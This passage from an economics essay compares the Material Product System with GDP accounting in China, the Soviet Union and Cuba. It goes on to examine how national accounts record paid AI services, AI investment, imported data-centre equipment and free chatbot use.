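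The years before 1978 pose a further difficulty because most of the GDP figure is NMP. The compilers converted the old national income figures as described earlier, using an estimate for the non-material sphere. If NMP and GDP grew at similar rates, that is partly because GDP was built from NMP. In *The “Real” Chinese Gross Domestic Product (GDP) for the Pre-Reform Period 1952–77*, Wu (1993) derived a different GDP series by combining published GDP for 1978–90 with his own reconstruction of NMP for 1952–90, so his series is not an independent check on NMP either.

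The estimate for the non-material sphere was rough. Banks, schools, hospitals and government offices had kept financial records, but the compilers could not obtain national totals from them. They relied heavily on wage statistics, along with budgets and tax data, and filled gaps with assumptions. For example, they assumed that a self-employed service worker in a town earned the average wage of workers in urban collective enterprises. Public institutions had not recorded depreciation, so the compilers estimated it at 2% of the original value of the institutions' assets. Under this method, a clinic that treated more patients with the same staff on the same pay would have added nothing extra to GDP.

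Estimates of Chinese growth differed even when they counted services. The US Census Bureau estimated that China's gross national product, a measure similar to GDP, grew by 8.6% a year between 1978 and 1989, compared with 9.1% in China's own index. Both figures include services, so the gap must come from something else, most likely the prices used to value output, since the American estimate was in 1981 dollars. This half-point gap is as large as the error in the earlier example, which left out a quarter of the economy.

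Banking was one of the omitted services. In the reconstruction, the imputed value of banking services rises from around 1% of GDP in the 1950s and 1960s to between 3.5% and 5.1% in 1991–95, so they grew much faster than the rest of the economy. Leaving them out would still have lowered measured growth, in current prices, by an average of only about 0.1 percentage points a year, because banking was such a small part of GDP for most of that time.

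## What happened when excluded services were let into the accounts

When a country starts counting an activity, it can publish a new total within months but may need years to collect good data, so the activity can stay under-counted long after the rule that excluded it is dropped. Statistical offices design their business registers, questionnaires and price surveys around the activities they already count, so at first they have few such tools for newly included services such as law firms or banks. They fall back on payrolls and government budgets, as the compilers of China's historical GDP did, and miss businesses that appear in neither.

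### Conversion keys in the Soviet Union

Soviet officials approved their first method for calculating GDP on 31 March 1988. It adjusted the existing MPS figures using "conversion keys", which resembled the adjustments in the earlier formula for turning NMP into GDP. Ivanov and Ryabushkin explain that the method suited the records the country already kept, so statisticians could produce a total without reforming those records first. They add that officials mislabelled the result as gross national product.

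At a forum in Sochi in October 1990, the Yale economist Richard Ruggles argued that Soviet statisticians could estimate a few totals such as GDP fairly easily, but that a full set of accounts would be far more complex (his paper is in Aven's *Economies in Transition*, 1991). In 1991 the statisticians decided to adopt the whole SNA in stages, according to *Introduction of the SNA into the Official Statistics of the Commonwealth* (Ivanov, Rjabushkin and Homenko, 1993). The Soviet Union broke up that December. Most of the former republics joined the Commonwealth of Independent States, whose statistical committee worked out the methods with help from the OECD and produced accounts of the former Soviet Union for 1988–90.

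Russia launched its own programme in October 1992 and had the first main parts of its accounts in the second half of the 1990s. Ivanov and Ryabushkin thought learning the new concepts was the simpler task, because Soviet specialists already knew them from international comparisons. Collecting the data was much harder. The country had to rebuild its business and bank accounting, reorganise its price and labour statistics, and set up a single register of enterprises. In 2021 they still listed gaps, including incomplete data on companies that operate in several regions.

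Only some of this delay can be due to the MPS. A planned economy that becomes a market economy needs new statistics whatever its production boundary was, because private firms do not report to a ministry. The foreword to the Sochi papers mentions two further problems, distorted prices and the spread of barter, which made any monetary figures less useful, for steel as much as for banking.

### China's missing services

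China is a better test of how long data lag behind a change in accounting rules, because its economy grew throughout the change and later censuses measured what statisticians had missed. China moved from the MPS to GDP in stages between 1985 and 1993. Xu Xianchun (2004), then head of national accounts at the statistics bureau, says in *National Economic Accounting and International Cooperation* that a 1992 draft standard followed SNA principles but kept some MPS items, which the bureau removed only in 2003.

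The first census of services led the bureau to raise its GDP figures for 1978 to 1993, as AsiaNews' *Richer China* recounts. The revision, published in 1995, raised GDP for 1993 by about a tenth because services turned out to be about a third larger than statisticians had thought. The bureau later undercounted GDP again. When it published the results of its first general economic census in December 2005, it raised GDP for 2004 by 16.8%.

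| China, 2004 | Before the census | After the census |
|---|---:|---:|
| GDP, trillion yuan | 13.7 | 16.0 |
| Services, trillion yuan | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| Services, % of GDP | 31.9 | 40.7 |
| Manufacturing and construction, % of GDP | 52.9 | 46.2 |
| Agriculture, % of GDP | 15.2 | 13.1 |
| Real GDP growth, % | 9.5 | 10.1 |

Li Deshui, the bureau's head, told reporters that services accounted for 93% of the revision. *China increases size of economy, no policy change* (Xu Dashan, 2005) quotes him as saying that the census had found service activities "that were not covered before". About a third of China's service output had been missing from its GDP, even though the country had been calculating GDP for almost twenty years.

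The MPS cannot have caused this directly. The 1995 revision had already corrected the figures up to 1993, so most of the gap probably opened in the eleven years after China dropped the MPS. Xu Xianchun saw an indirect effect. A year before the census results came out, he called services the weakest part of the accounts because the MPS had taught statisticians to care only about material products. In 2004 his department was still planning its first regular sample survey of service businesses. He also said that private firms were multiplying and that many were small, moved often and kept incomplete books, which would have been a problem under any system.

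Leaving out these services made growth look slower than it was. If the whole correction to growth in 2004 came from output that statisticians had missed, the growth formula implies that this output grew by nearly 14% that year, while the counted part grew by 9.5%. The correction to average growth over 1979–2004 was smaller. AP's *China* (2006) reports that it was 0.2 percentage points, which raised the average to 9.6% a year.

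Over 26 years, an extra 0.2 percentage points of growth a year adds up to about 5% more real output, but the revision raised nominal GDP for 2004 by 16.8%. The bureau revised only the years from 1993, so it must have attributed most of the added nominal GDP to higher prices. It had little evidence for that split, because a census of sales can't separate price from volume and China had no price index for services sold to businesses. Xu Xianchun says that statisticians adjusted computer services, accounting and advertising for inflation with indices meant for other things.

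Later censuses added less to GDP. The next two raised it by 4.4% and 3.4%, and the 2018 census by less than either, according to China Services Info's *China revises preliminary calculation of 2018 GDP*. The smaller revisions could mean that coverage had improved, though a census would miss any activity its designers did not look for. In 2007 Xu and Ljungwall argued in *What is the Real Size of China's Economy?* that services plausibly made up at least 45% to 55% of GDP. If the output of goods was measured correctly, their range implies that official GDP was still between 8% and 32% too low after the big revision. The next two revisions were both below that range.

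Housing shows that a service can be within the production boundary and covered by the data but still be undervalued. When Chinese and Canadian statisticians recalculated the value of China's housing services for 2000, adding repairs and other costs to the depreciation that China already counted, it rose from 194 billion yuan to 445 billion. The increase of about 250 billion yuan came from valuing the same housing differently, so no census could have found it.

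### Cuba puts a higher value on free services

Cuba also argued with the United Nations over value, in its case the value of health care and education. It had used the MPS since 1961 and switched to the SNA in the early 1990s. The SNA already counted free clinics and schools at their cost to the state, but in 2003 the Cuban government began to value them above cost and also added consumer subsidies.

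The country's central bank gave two reasons, according to Reuters' *Cuba's GDP jumps up 15pc with new formula* (2005). The first was that the standard method gave free services "no profit or added value". This was half right, because the SNA allows them no profit but does count the wages of doctors and teachers as value added. The second was that those wages, about $15 a month on average, were a poor measure of cost, because Cubans also received cheap rent, utilities and other subsidised services. This is a fair point. If a government pays its doctors mostly in kind and its statisticians record only the cash, they will understate the cost of health care.

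The government never published its formula. An anonymous Cuban economist quoted in *The Cuban Economy Today* (Mesa-Lago 2005) said that officials multiplied the number of heart operations by their price abroad, and valued a televised English course at what it would have cost on cassette in another country. Few Cubans could have paid such prices, so a figure calculated this way is closer to what the services would have cost elsewhere than to what Cuba spent or earned.

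The United Nations Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC) stopped publishing Cuba's GDP in 2005 while it studied the method. In 2008 it sent three technical missions to Havana to work on the figures with Cuban statisticians. Oficina Nacional de Estadísticas' *Series de Cuentas Nacionales de Cuba 1996-2007* (2008) contains the resulting figures, so readers can compare three versions of the figures for the same years.

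| Cuban GDP, billions of pesos at current prices | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the new formula | 28.2 | 29.6 | 30.7 |
| With the new formula, as published in 2005 | 32.7 | 33.8 | 36.1 |
| After the work with ECLAC, 2008 | 30.6 | 31.7 | 33.6 |

The formula added between 14% and 18% to GDP, and about half of that addition remained in the final version. The Cuban statistics office defended this remainder on different grounds, saying that some 2,200 government bodies had been recording too little of their real spending. They had left out depreciation, had not paid a payroll tax that other employers paid, and had bought supplies at prices distorted by taxes and subsidies. Correcting such omissions is consistent with valuing services at cost, so the final version looks much less like a rejection of the SNA than the first did. However, the office had complete budget records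 only for 2007 and had to estimate the earlier years.

The effect on growth was more controversial. For 2003, Cuba's economy minister announced growth of 2.6% by the international method and 3.8% with free services and subsidies included. For 2004, Cuba reported 5% and ECLAC estimated 3%. If the formula's additions made up 15% of GDP, they must have grown by about 16% in 2004 to produce that gap. Outsiders could not tell how much of this growth came from more operations and lessons and how much came from officials assigning them higher prices.

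Halving the addition to the level did not remove the extra growth. The 2008 series still shows growth of 3.8% in 2003, raises the 2004 figure to 5.8%, and shows 11.2% for 2005. The earlier official rate for 2005 was 11.8%, according to *Cuba*, a review of that year by ECLAC (CEPAL in Spanish). Social and personal services, which include health and education, supplied three quarters of the growth in 2005. But exports rose by 2.9 billion pesos that year at constant prices, while government consumption, which includes the free services, rose by only 1.0 billion. Much of the growth therefore seems to have come from the doctors and other professionals whose services Cuba was selling to Venezuela.

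Critics objected most to the loss of comparability. Phil Peters of the Lexington Institute, an American think tank, told the Financial Times (*Cuba's growth improves under own measure of economic activity*, 2005) that the new figure was useful as a hypothetical measure but "can't be confused with GDP measurements in other economies". A diplomat in Havana suggested publishing both figures, which is close to what a satellite account does.

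Mesa-Lago went further and called the official growth rate for 2004 "bogus", but one of his arguments fails. An earlier change of base year had raised the level of GDP by 60% in each year from 1996 to 2000, and he reasoned that if this continued, ECLAC's 3% growth was really 1.2%. However, multiplying every year's GDP by the same number does not change the growth rate.

*Availability and Reliability of Official Statistics in Cuba* (2022) points out that nobody outside the government knows how Cuba values its public services, so the method could change from one year to the next. In the first quarter of 2022, Cuba reported GDP growth of 10.9%, with education growing by 81.7%.

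ECLAC accepted the method in 2008. Frank (2008) reported this based on what the head of Cuba's statistics office said and could not reach ECLAC for comment, but ECLAC had already published Cuban figures that July without its usual reservations. The dispute suggests that free AI could be hard to value, since it took five years to agree on a figure for Cuba's free services even though they had payrolls and budgets.

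### Banking, software, research and data

Market economies have also added activities to GDP that they once left out, for reasons unrelated to Marxist doctrine. In most cases statisticians already knew about the spending but treated it as a cost of making something else.

In the earlier example, the factory buys services worth 10 from the bureau, and GDP is 66. Suppose statisticians decide that those services are software, which the factory will use for several years. The purchase then counts as investment and is no longer subtracted from the factory's value added, so GDP rises to 76 although production has not changed. Net domestic product rises by less because the software depreciates. If the factory spends 10 every year only to replace old programs, net domestic product stays at 60.

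Banking was treated differently. Under the 1968 SNA, statisticians estimated the value of the services that banks funded from interest margins, but then deducted all of it as a cost to business in general. Under the 1993 SNA, they were to divide it among the banks' customers. If a household receives $300 of such services on its deposit, GDP rises by $300, but if a company receives them, they remain a cost and GDP does not change. Ivanov and Ryabushkin note that specialists argued over the treatment for decades, and that the 2008 SNA refined it again.

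| | Change in the SNA | Effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Bank services paid for through interest | 1993 | About 1% in the European Union, which adopted the change in 2005 |
| Software as investment | 1993 | Between 1% and 2% in the United States, which adopted it in 1999 |
| Research as investment | 2008 | About 2.5% in the United States for 2012, adopted in 2013 |
| Data as investment | 2025 | Not yet known |

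Few countries have had time to apply the rule on data. In an early experimental estimate, Statistics Canada put Canadian investment in data, databases and data science at 29 to 40 billion Canadian dollars in 2018. That is less than 2% of Canada's GDP, which already included part of this investment as software or research.

For AI that businesses pay for, these changes are a better precedent than the MPS. A company that buys access to a model is in much the same position as one that bought software in 1990. The purchase is in its books, and statisticians have to decide whether it is a cost or an investment. Each earlier change added a percent or two to GDP, which suggests that the effect of this decision might be similar in size. That is far less than the quarter of net output that MPS rules removed from Canada's accounts.

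It took 25 years for the SNA to change its treatment of bank services, and the European Union took another 12 to apply the new rule, so a long delay is not evidence that doctrine is the cause. Statisticians can correct an omission quickly if somebody has kept records of the omitted activity. Once the United States decided to count research as investment, it could revise its GDP back to 1929, partly because the government had surveyed companies' research spending since the 1950s for other purposes.

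These precedents are of little help in measuring free AI. Companies spent money whenever they bought or made research and software, and statisticians could work out banks' hidden charges from interest rates. Using a free chatbot to plan a holiday produces neither a payment nor an interest margin. It is closer to unpaid cooking at home, which no version of the SNA has counted in GDP.

### Did leaving services out lead planners to neglect them?

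Neither *Transformation from MPS to SNA* nor Belkindas shows that leaving services out of the MPS caused planners to neglect them. If it did, under-counting AI today could lead governments to neglect it too. *Transformation from MPS to SNA* says that China neglected non-material services in the MPS era, but the passage is about the accounts. From the 1980s, Chinese statisticians estimated household spending on these services but never properly connected the estimates to the main tables. Belkindas makes a similar complaint about Soviet statistics.

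Cuba is a strong counterexample. It used the MPS for about three decades, during which its government built the free schools and clinics that it later wanted GDP to reflect. The services that the MPS did count did not obviously benefit from being counted. Retail trade, for example, was included, but Soviet shops were famous for their queues.

A common cause seems more likely. Planners gave priority to industry, partly for doctrinal reasons, and wanted accounts that would help them direct it. This could have held back both the supply of some services and the statistics about them. It would also explain why Chinese services expanded in the 1980s, when the MPS was still the core of the accounts but the government had begun to allow more private business.

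China's 2004 revision is a small test of whether better figures change policy. When Li announced that services were nearly 50% larger than the government had believed, he also said that the government would not change its economic policy or exchange-rate system as a result.

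## How the present accounts record AI that is paid for

Under the System of National Accounts (SNA), any service that is sold counts as production, whether or not it is material. The Material Product System (MPS) is therefore weakest as a precedent when the AI is paid for. Statisticians still have to classify each purchase, because its type determines how the spending enters GDP.

### A subscription, a metered tool and a new model

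A household that pays $20 for a month's use of a chatbot makes a final purchase. If the provider and its suppliers are all in the household's country and the household cuts no other spending, GDP rises by $20.

A firm that buys the same service has bought an input. In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) of the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) give the example of a software company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting program for $100. As with the translation agency in the earlier example, the $25 is intermediate consumption, and the value added of the AI company ($25) and the software company ($75) adds up to the $100 the customer paid. The BEA economists warn against taking $25 as the full worth of the AI. If the tool made the programmers more productive, the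 gain is in the software company's surplus, where nobody can separate it from other profits.

The effect on GDP depends on what happens to the buyer's sales. Suppose the software company was selling the program for $100 before it bought the tool, and its sales stay the same. The AI company's $25 of value added is new, but the software company's value added falls from $100 to $75, so GDP does not change. This is correct, because final buyers are getting no more than before. If the tool saves programmers' time, GDP will rise when they use that time to produce something else.

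The accounts count training a model as investment. In another example from the BEA economists, a telecommunications company develops an AI customer-service program in-house. It does research worth $50 and writes software worth $50, and the BEA records $100 of investment even though the company has sold nothing. The BEA estimates research mainly from surveys of company spending. If an AI company rents computers to train a model, the rent is an input, but GDP still includes it as part of the cost of the model. The MPS, by contrast, classed scientific research as non-material.

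Brookings' *Counting AI* argues that GDP misses most of firms' investment in AI because current rules treat most spending on building models, curating datasets, writing prompt libraries and reorganising work as an ordinary cost. This is right for reorganising work, which the SNA does not count as an asset, and largely right for datasets until countries adopt the 2025 rule on data. It seems wrong for models, because national accountants reclassify research and in-house software as investment even if a company deducts the cost from profits in its own books.

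Whether a payment for AI is a cost or an investment can also depend on the contract. Under the SNA, a software licence is an asset if the buyer expects to use it in production for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. Regular payments without a long-term contract count as buying a service. Suppose one firm pays $300 at the start for three years' use of a program, and another pays $100 a year for the same program. The $300 counts as investment and adds $300 to GDP. The yearly payments count as the buyer's costs and cancel out the provider's sales, so GDP over the three years is $300 higher in the first case. Net domestic product is the same either way, because the licence has lost all its value by the end of the three years. A firm that pays for AI by the month, or by the amount it uses, therefore adds less to GDP than one that spends the same sum on a long licence.

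### When the provider is abroad

If the household pays its $20 to a foreign provider, consumption and imports both rise by $20, and GDP stays the same. No production goes uncounted, because GDP measures what a country produces, and this service was produced in the provider's country, which records it as an export.

A firm's purchase from abroad can even lower GDP. Suppose a British publisher employs a translator for $25 and then switches to an American AI model at the same price. If the publisher's sales stay the same, its value added falls by $25, and British GDP falls by the same amount until the translator finds other work. The table gives the effects on the buyer's country, assuming that every domestic provider uses only domestic inputs.

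| Payment | How statisticians record it | Change in GDP, domestic provider | Change in GDP, foreign provider |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| A household subscribes for $20 | Final consumption | +$20 | $0 |
| A firm pays $25 and its sales stay the same | Intermediate consumption | $0 | −$25 |
| A firm pays $25 and sells $40 more to final buyers | Intermediate consumption | +$40 | +$15 |
| An AI company spends $50 on training a model | Investment | +$50 | $0 |

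For a country that imports most of its AI, the services themselves should add little to GDP, and this small contribution is easy to mistake for under-counting.

If a spending survey includes the household's $20 foreign purchase but the import is missing from the trade figures, GDP calculated from spending will be $20 too high. The MPS comparison would suggest an undercount instead.

It can also be hard to say which country the provider is in. Suppose an American company trains a model at home, gives the rights to an Irish subsidiary and answers British customers' questions from computers in Sweden. The Swedish data centre earns a fee for computing, and the rest of the customers' payments count towards the GDP of whichever country is home to the model's owner. The Office for National Statistics lists residency and economic ownership among its unsolved problems in measuring AI in Britain, and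 Coyle and Poquiz name cross-border inputs as one of the main gaps in economic statistics on AI. A draft United Nations chapter on digitalization recommends making computer and information services a top-level category in the balance of payments. That would make these flows easier to find, but it would not separate AI from other computing.

### AI as a type of software in the 2025 SNA

The 2008 SNA does not mention AI, though it covers AI as software and research. When international organisations began to revise it, they asked a task team on digitalization how to make AI more visible. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *DZ.7 Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* sets out the team's recommendation to keep AI within software but show it on a separate line, as an "of which" item. The paper defines AI as a computer program that runs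 a system capable of recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction in a way that emulates humans.

A separate line would not change GDP, because AI software already counts as investment. The note's other recommendations mostly concern where AI ends and something else begins:

- Statisticians should count the cost of preparing training data as investment in data, so that they do not count it twice. This creates an inconsistency, because a company that sells a model will probably include the cost of the data in the price, while the recorded value of a model built for the company's own use will exclude it.
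- A continuing feed of data, such as the weather reports that an autonomous tractor needs, is an intermediate input.
- The tractor itself is a tractor. A farmer who buys one has not bought any AI as far as the accounts are concerned, just as the buyer of an ordinary machine with built-in software has not bought software.

When the United Nations consulted on the note, only 4 of 48 replies opposed adding intelligent systems to the definition of intellectual property products, the group of assets that includes software and research. Respondents agreed less about a separate line for AI. Some said it would be hard to tell AI software from other software, and some wanted confirmation that the line would be voluntary.

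According to the Office for National Statistics, the 2025 SNA brings AI into the framework, but Britain has not yet adopted that standard. Highfill and Samuels point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US accounts have no line for AI either. The BEA is preparing for the new standard by developing experimental estimates of data as an asset.

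Despite its name, the new line would cover only AI systems that companies own, because it belongs to the list of assets. Subscriptions and metered use are services, and to count them separately statisticians would need new entries in the product classifications, which the note also requested. The note described a separate industry category for AI as less urgent, since most AI came from existing software and consulting firms. That judgement looks dated, as Carollo and colleagues report that companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable share of the American software industry's output.

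### Why AI is hard to find in the figures

The BEA economists cannot look up AI in their supply and use tables, which record what each industry produces and who buys it, because no category contains only AI. To explain the problem, they point out that American statisticians keep separate figures for three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have only one general category for engineering services.

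The missing detail does not lower GDP, but other government sources do little to supply it. Trade statistics group AI chips with other chips. A survey of business research first asked about AI in 2019, when 2,590 companies reported some spending, but later surveys have not covered AI consistently. Another survey found that about 0.5% of private firms sold AI technology in 2016–18. Commercial data firms sell estimates of AI revenue, but a statistical agency may not be able to afford them. Companies' financial reports are free, but they do not always separate American from foreign production.

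Paid AI is no easier to measure from the buyers' side. In December 2025, about 18% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, but the survey was not designed to measure how heavily they used it. Brookings proposes collecting data from AI providers instead, because they already count the tokens, or fragments of text, that their models process. These counts would be converted into a common unit and published by industry and region. The resulting index would show who uses AI, but accountants would still need to know what the users paid. Often there is no separate payment, because software companies add AI features to existing products without raising the price.

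The sellers of AI models should be easier to find than the small private firms that complicated China's service statistics. Carollo and colleagues write that a handful of companies dominate the training of large models in the United States, and a statistical agency is unlikely to overlook companies of that size. It could more easily miss small firms that build products with the models.

### Official accounts of AI

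Statistical agencies can measure an activity that is spread across industries by compiling a satellite account, which rearranges figures from the main accounts. The BEA has done this for the marine economy, which was 1.8% of American GDP in 2022, and the digital economy, which was 10.0%. Its economists describe how they would do the same for AI. They would choose the product categories that contain AI, estimate AI's share of each, and then use the supply and use tables to work out the value added and employment from producing it.

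The middle step is the hard one. *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, April 2026) still gave no figure for it. According to the paper, new government surveys could solve the problem but would take many years.

In June 2026 the BEA's director, Vipin Arora (2026), promised experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year, covering data-centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities. In late November the BEA still listed these statistics as planned. By then it called their subject "super intelligence", because President Trump had ordered the executive branch in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

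The scope of these statistics will matter as much as their accuracy. In 2025, the BEA's economists said only that one could argue for including data-centre construction, while Arora lists it first. Including it could make the AI economy look much larger even if people bought no more AI. An AI account would also overlap with other satellite accounts. Software is already part of the digital economy account, for example, so nobody could add an AI share of GDP to the 10.0%.

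Britain is at an earlier stage. The Office for National Statistics plans a thematic account (the 2025 SNA's name for a satellite account) and has identified the product categories it considers relevant to AI and explained why it chose them.

### An "AI GDP" of $250 billion

Korinek and McKelvey estimated what they call AI GDP before official data were available. They define it as the GDP of an imaginary island that contains all American data centres and AI laboratories, buys electricity and labour from the mainland, and sells it AI services. They estimate that AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, up from $42 billion in 2023.

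They start from projections of data centres' electricity use. They use the power needs of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by rental prices. This gives the $219 billion of spending on AI computing in 2025 mentioned earlier.

| AI GDP, 2025 | Billions of dollars | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---:|---|
| Training and research | 109.6 | Half of computing spending |
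| AI services | 164.4 | The other half, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Less electricity | −11.9 | Power used, at industrial prices |
| Less labour for AI services | −11.0 | 10% of computing spending on services |
| Less data-centre labour | −0.4 | A fixed number of staff for a given amount of rack space |
| AI GDP | 250.7 | |

The estimate depends heavily on two of its assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey have almost no data on how companies divide their computing between training models and answering questions, so they assume an even split. AI GDP would be about $268 billion if 70% went on answering questions, and about $233 billion if only 30% did. The estimate is more sensitive to the multiplier of 1.5, which represents what AI companies earn above the cost of computing. AI GDP would be about $223 billion with a multiplier of 1.25, and about $306 billion with a multiplier of 2.

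As a check, they also estimated computing from worldwide chip sales. They consider the two estimates consistent after allowing for the difference in coverage, but the agreement is loose, since global spending grew by 291% in 2024 and American spending by 145%.

The biggest conceptual difference between AI GDP and the standard accounts is the treatment of labour. In the standard accounts, wages are part of an industry's value added, but Korinek and McKelvey subtract them to separate what computers produce from what people produce. Adding back the wages they subtract would raise the total to about $262 billion, but would still leave out the salaries of the researchers who design the models, which an ordinary estimate of research investment would include.

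The $164 billion estimate for AI services starts from computing rather than sales, so it includes answers that nobody paid for, valued at one and a half times the cost of computing them. It is also a gross figure, so it does not subtract depreciation on chips that may soon be obsolete. A net measure like the one the MPS used would be lower, perhaps much lower.

Korinek and McKelvey compare the $250 billion of AI GDP with the revenues of American passenger airlines. This understates AI's relative size, because airline revenues include the cost of fuel and other purchases, while AI GDP excludes the cost of electricity. American GDP is a better comparison. It is roughly $30 trillion, so $250 billion is a little under 1% of it.

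The nominal figure of 1% of GDP mainly combines activity that the official accounts spread over many industries, rather than output that statisticians have missed. Research on models should already be in GDP as investment, and services sold to businesses are included through the buyers' output. Korinek and McKelvey do not think mismeasurement of AI is now large enough to change the headline figures materially. Their quality-adjusted version of AI GDP grows far faster, but that growth depends on how they measure prices.

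### Data centres and imported chips

Investment in AI is much easier to see in the accounts than AI services. Servers are final purchases, and the BEA publishes a line for computers and related equipment every quarter. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that this line grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, and software at 9.6%. A component adds roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate to GDP growth, so if computers were 1% of GDP, growth of 37.4% would add almost 0.4 percentage points.

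Much of this equipment comes from abroad. In November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) revised growth for the quarter up from 3.4% to 4.3%. The revision also raised both AI-related investment and AI-related imports. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn calculates that imports of computers and chips, which are subtracted from GDP, roughly offset the growth from investment in computers and software. Chinn's calculation does not separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, where more of the work is domestic.

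Analysts quoted by the Russian newspaper Kommersant estimated the subtraction for imported AI equipment at about 1.5 percentage points of growth that quarter. The newspaper wrongly concluded that investment in AI was holding back the American economy. An imported server also counts as investment, or as inventory if it has not yet been installed, so the import can lower measured growth only if statisticians record the two entries in different quarters or miss one of them.

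In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to economic growth, then adjust for net exports of computers and parts. They find that these items together added meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, with software and computers adding the most. The net effect varied widely from quarter to quarter because a surge of imports offset much of the investment in some quarters.

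Some imported computers go to households instead of data centres. To allow for this, Soto and colleagues reduce the weight of computer imports according to the share of capital goods in all imports of capital and consumer goods. If that share is 60%, they count 60% of the weight. But data centres probably buy a larger share of imported computers than businesses do of imported goods in general. If so, the method subtracts too little for imports and makes AI's contribution look too large.

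The categories are also too broad. Software includes payroll programs, and power facilities include those that serve ordinary factories. Companies' reports of their investment have the same problem. Amazon is consistently the largest spender among the big technology companies, but servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of its spending goes to warehouses and deliveries.

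When calculating GDP, statisticians subtract imported equipment only when it arrives. If an American company uses an imported server to provide $20,000 of computing a year, that computing counts as domestic production each year. If households buy it, or a laboratory uses it to train a model, it adds $20,000 a year to GDP, less the cost of any imported inputs. If other businesses buy it, it raises GDP only to the extent that their own output grows or they spend less on imports.

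## Free AI use that has no price

A free chatbot is inside the production boundary of the 2025 SNA, which includes any service that a producer supplies to someone else, whether or not the user pays. The service is hard to value because statisticians value a commercial company's output at the price it charges, and here the price is zero.

### How few users pay

Card records give the best evidence on how many Americans pay for generative AI. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses 114 billion credit and debit card transactions by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. It identifies payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI from the transaction descriptions, and excludes free use and purchases by businesses. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four providers; 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all paying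 consumers had plans that cost $30 a month or less.

Other estimates are broadly similar. PYMNTS's *AI Power Users Spend Like Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 4.5% of consumers pay for ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. *Everyone Says They Use AI. Almost Nobody Pays For It* (Illingworth, 2026) cites bank figures indicating that about 2% of households at PNC and about 3% at Bank of America pay for AI.

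Far more people use AI than pay for it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports survey data showing that 56% of American adults used generative AI by late 2025. If 2.9% of adults pay, that is about one user in twenty. The worldwide share seems similar. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had 15.5 million subscribers to its standard plan in May 2025 and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so just under 4% were paying.

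Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in their own survey of AI users that 25.5% had access to a paid subscription, which does not fit the consumer card data. Some of those people probably use an account that an employer pays for, which would not appear in the card data. People who answer online surveys may also be keener on AI than other users.

### Who covers the cost

Somebody has to pay for the computers that serve free users, and the effect on GDP depends on who does.

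Paying customers often cover the cost of free AI use. Suppose a chatbot has twenty users who each cost $0.50 a month to serve, and one of them pays $20 a month for a better version. That $20 is all counted in GDP, and it covers the $10 cost of serving all twenty users. If statisticians also added $9.50 for the nineteen free users, they would count the same computing twice. *Treatment of "Free" Digital Products in the "Core" National Accounts*, a guidance note by Reinsdorf and Ribarsky for the revision of the SNA, therefore warns against correcting the price of the free product without also correcting the marked-up price that pays for it.

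Advertisers can also cover the cost, as they have for broadcast television since the 1950s. *Recording and Valuing "Free" Products in an SNA Satellite Account* (Heys and Rassier, 2022) gives an example in which an online platform provides households with free services worth $20. The platform sells advertising for $275 to a manufacturer, which sells households a product for $300. GDP is $510, the sum of the $300 that households spend and $210 of software that the platform writes for its own use. The $20 is part of the $300, because the manufacturer's price has to cover its advertising. People who use the platform but never buy the product get a service that the product's buyers pay for, but the total for all households is still right.

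The hardest case is a company that covers the cost of free use with investors' money. Reinsdorf and Ribarsky suggest a test for whether GDP is missing a free product. If statisticians recorded a company's costs but missed much of its output, the company would tend to show a loss in the accounts. They find it reassuring that suppliers of free products usually show a surplus. An AI company that loses money on its free users fails this test.

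They answer that such losses are mostly a matter of timing. A young platform gives its service away to attract users and charges higher prices later, so in a total as broad as GDP, the profits of mature platforms should offset the losses of young ones. This argument is less convincing for chatbots, because the whole industry is young and its companies are expanding at the same time. Reinsdorf and Ribarsky accept that the output of a company with free products will be understated while it grows rapidly, though they expect the effect on GDP to be negligible.

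A company might also argue that serving free users is an investment because they provide data for training its models. But under the guidance, the cost of serving them counts as investment in data only if the company attracts users solely to collect their data. It would not count for a chatbot company that also hopes to sell them subscriptions.

### Adding free users to the factory example

In the earlier example of a factory and a service bureau, net material product (NMP) was 55 and GDP was 66. Suppose the bureau is an AI company in the non-material sphere, and it buys another 3 worth of electricity to serve free users. The factory generates this electricity without extra material inputs, so its output rises from 100 to 103. The company's investors bear the cost.

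The factory's value added rises from 50 to 53. The AI company's sales stay at 20, but its inputs rise from 4 to 7, so its value added falls from 16 to 13. GDP stays at 66, although the economy produces more electricity and people get answers they did not get before. If statisticians valued the free answers at their cost of 3, the AI company's output would be 23 and GDP would be 69.

Net material product (NMP) rises from 55 to 58 because the Material Product System (MPS) treats the AI company's electricity as final consumption. The new figure is output of 103 less 40 of inputs and 5 of depreciation.

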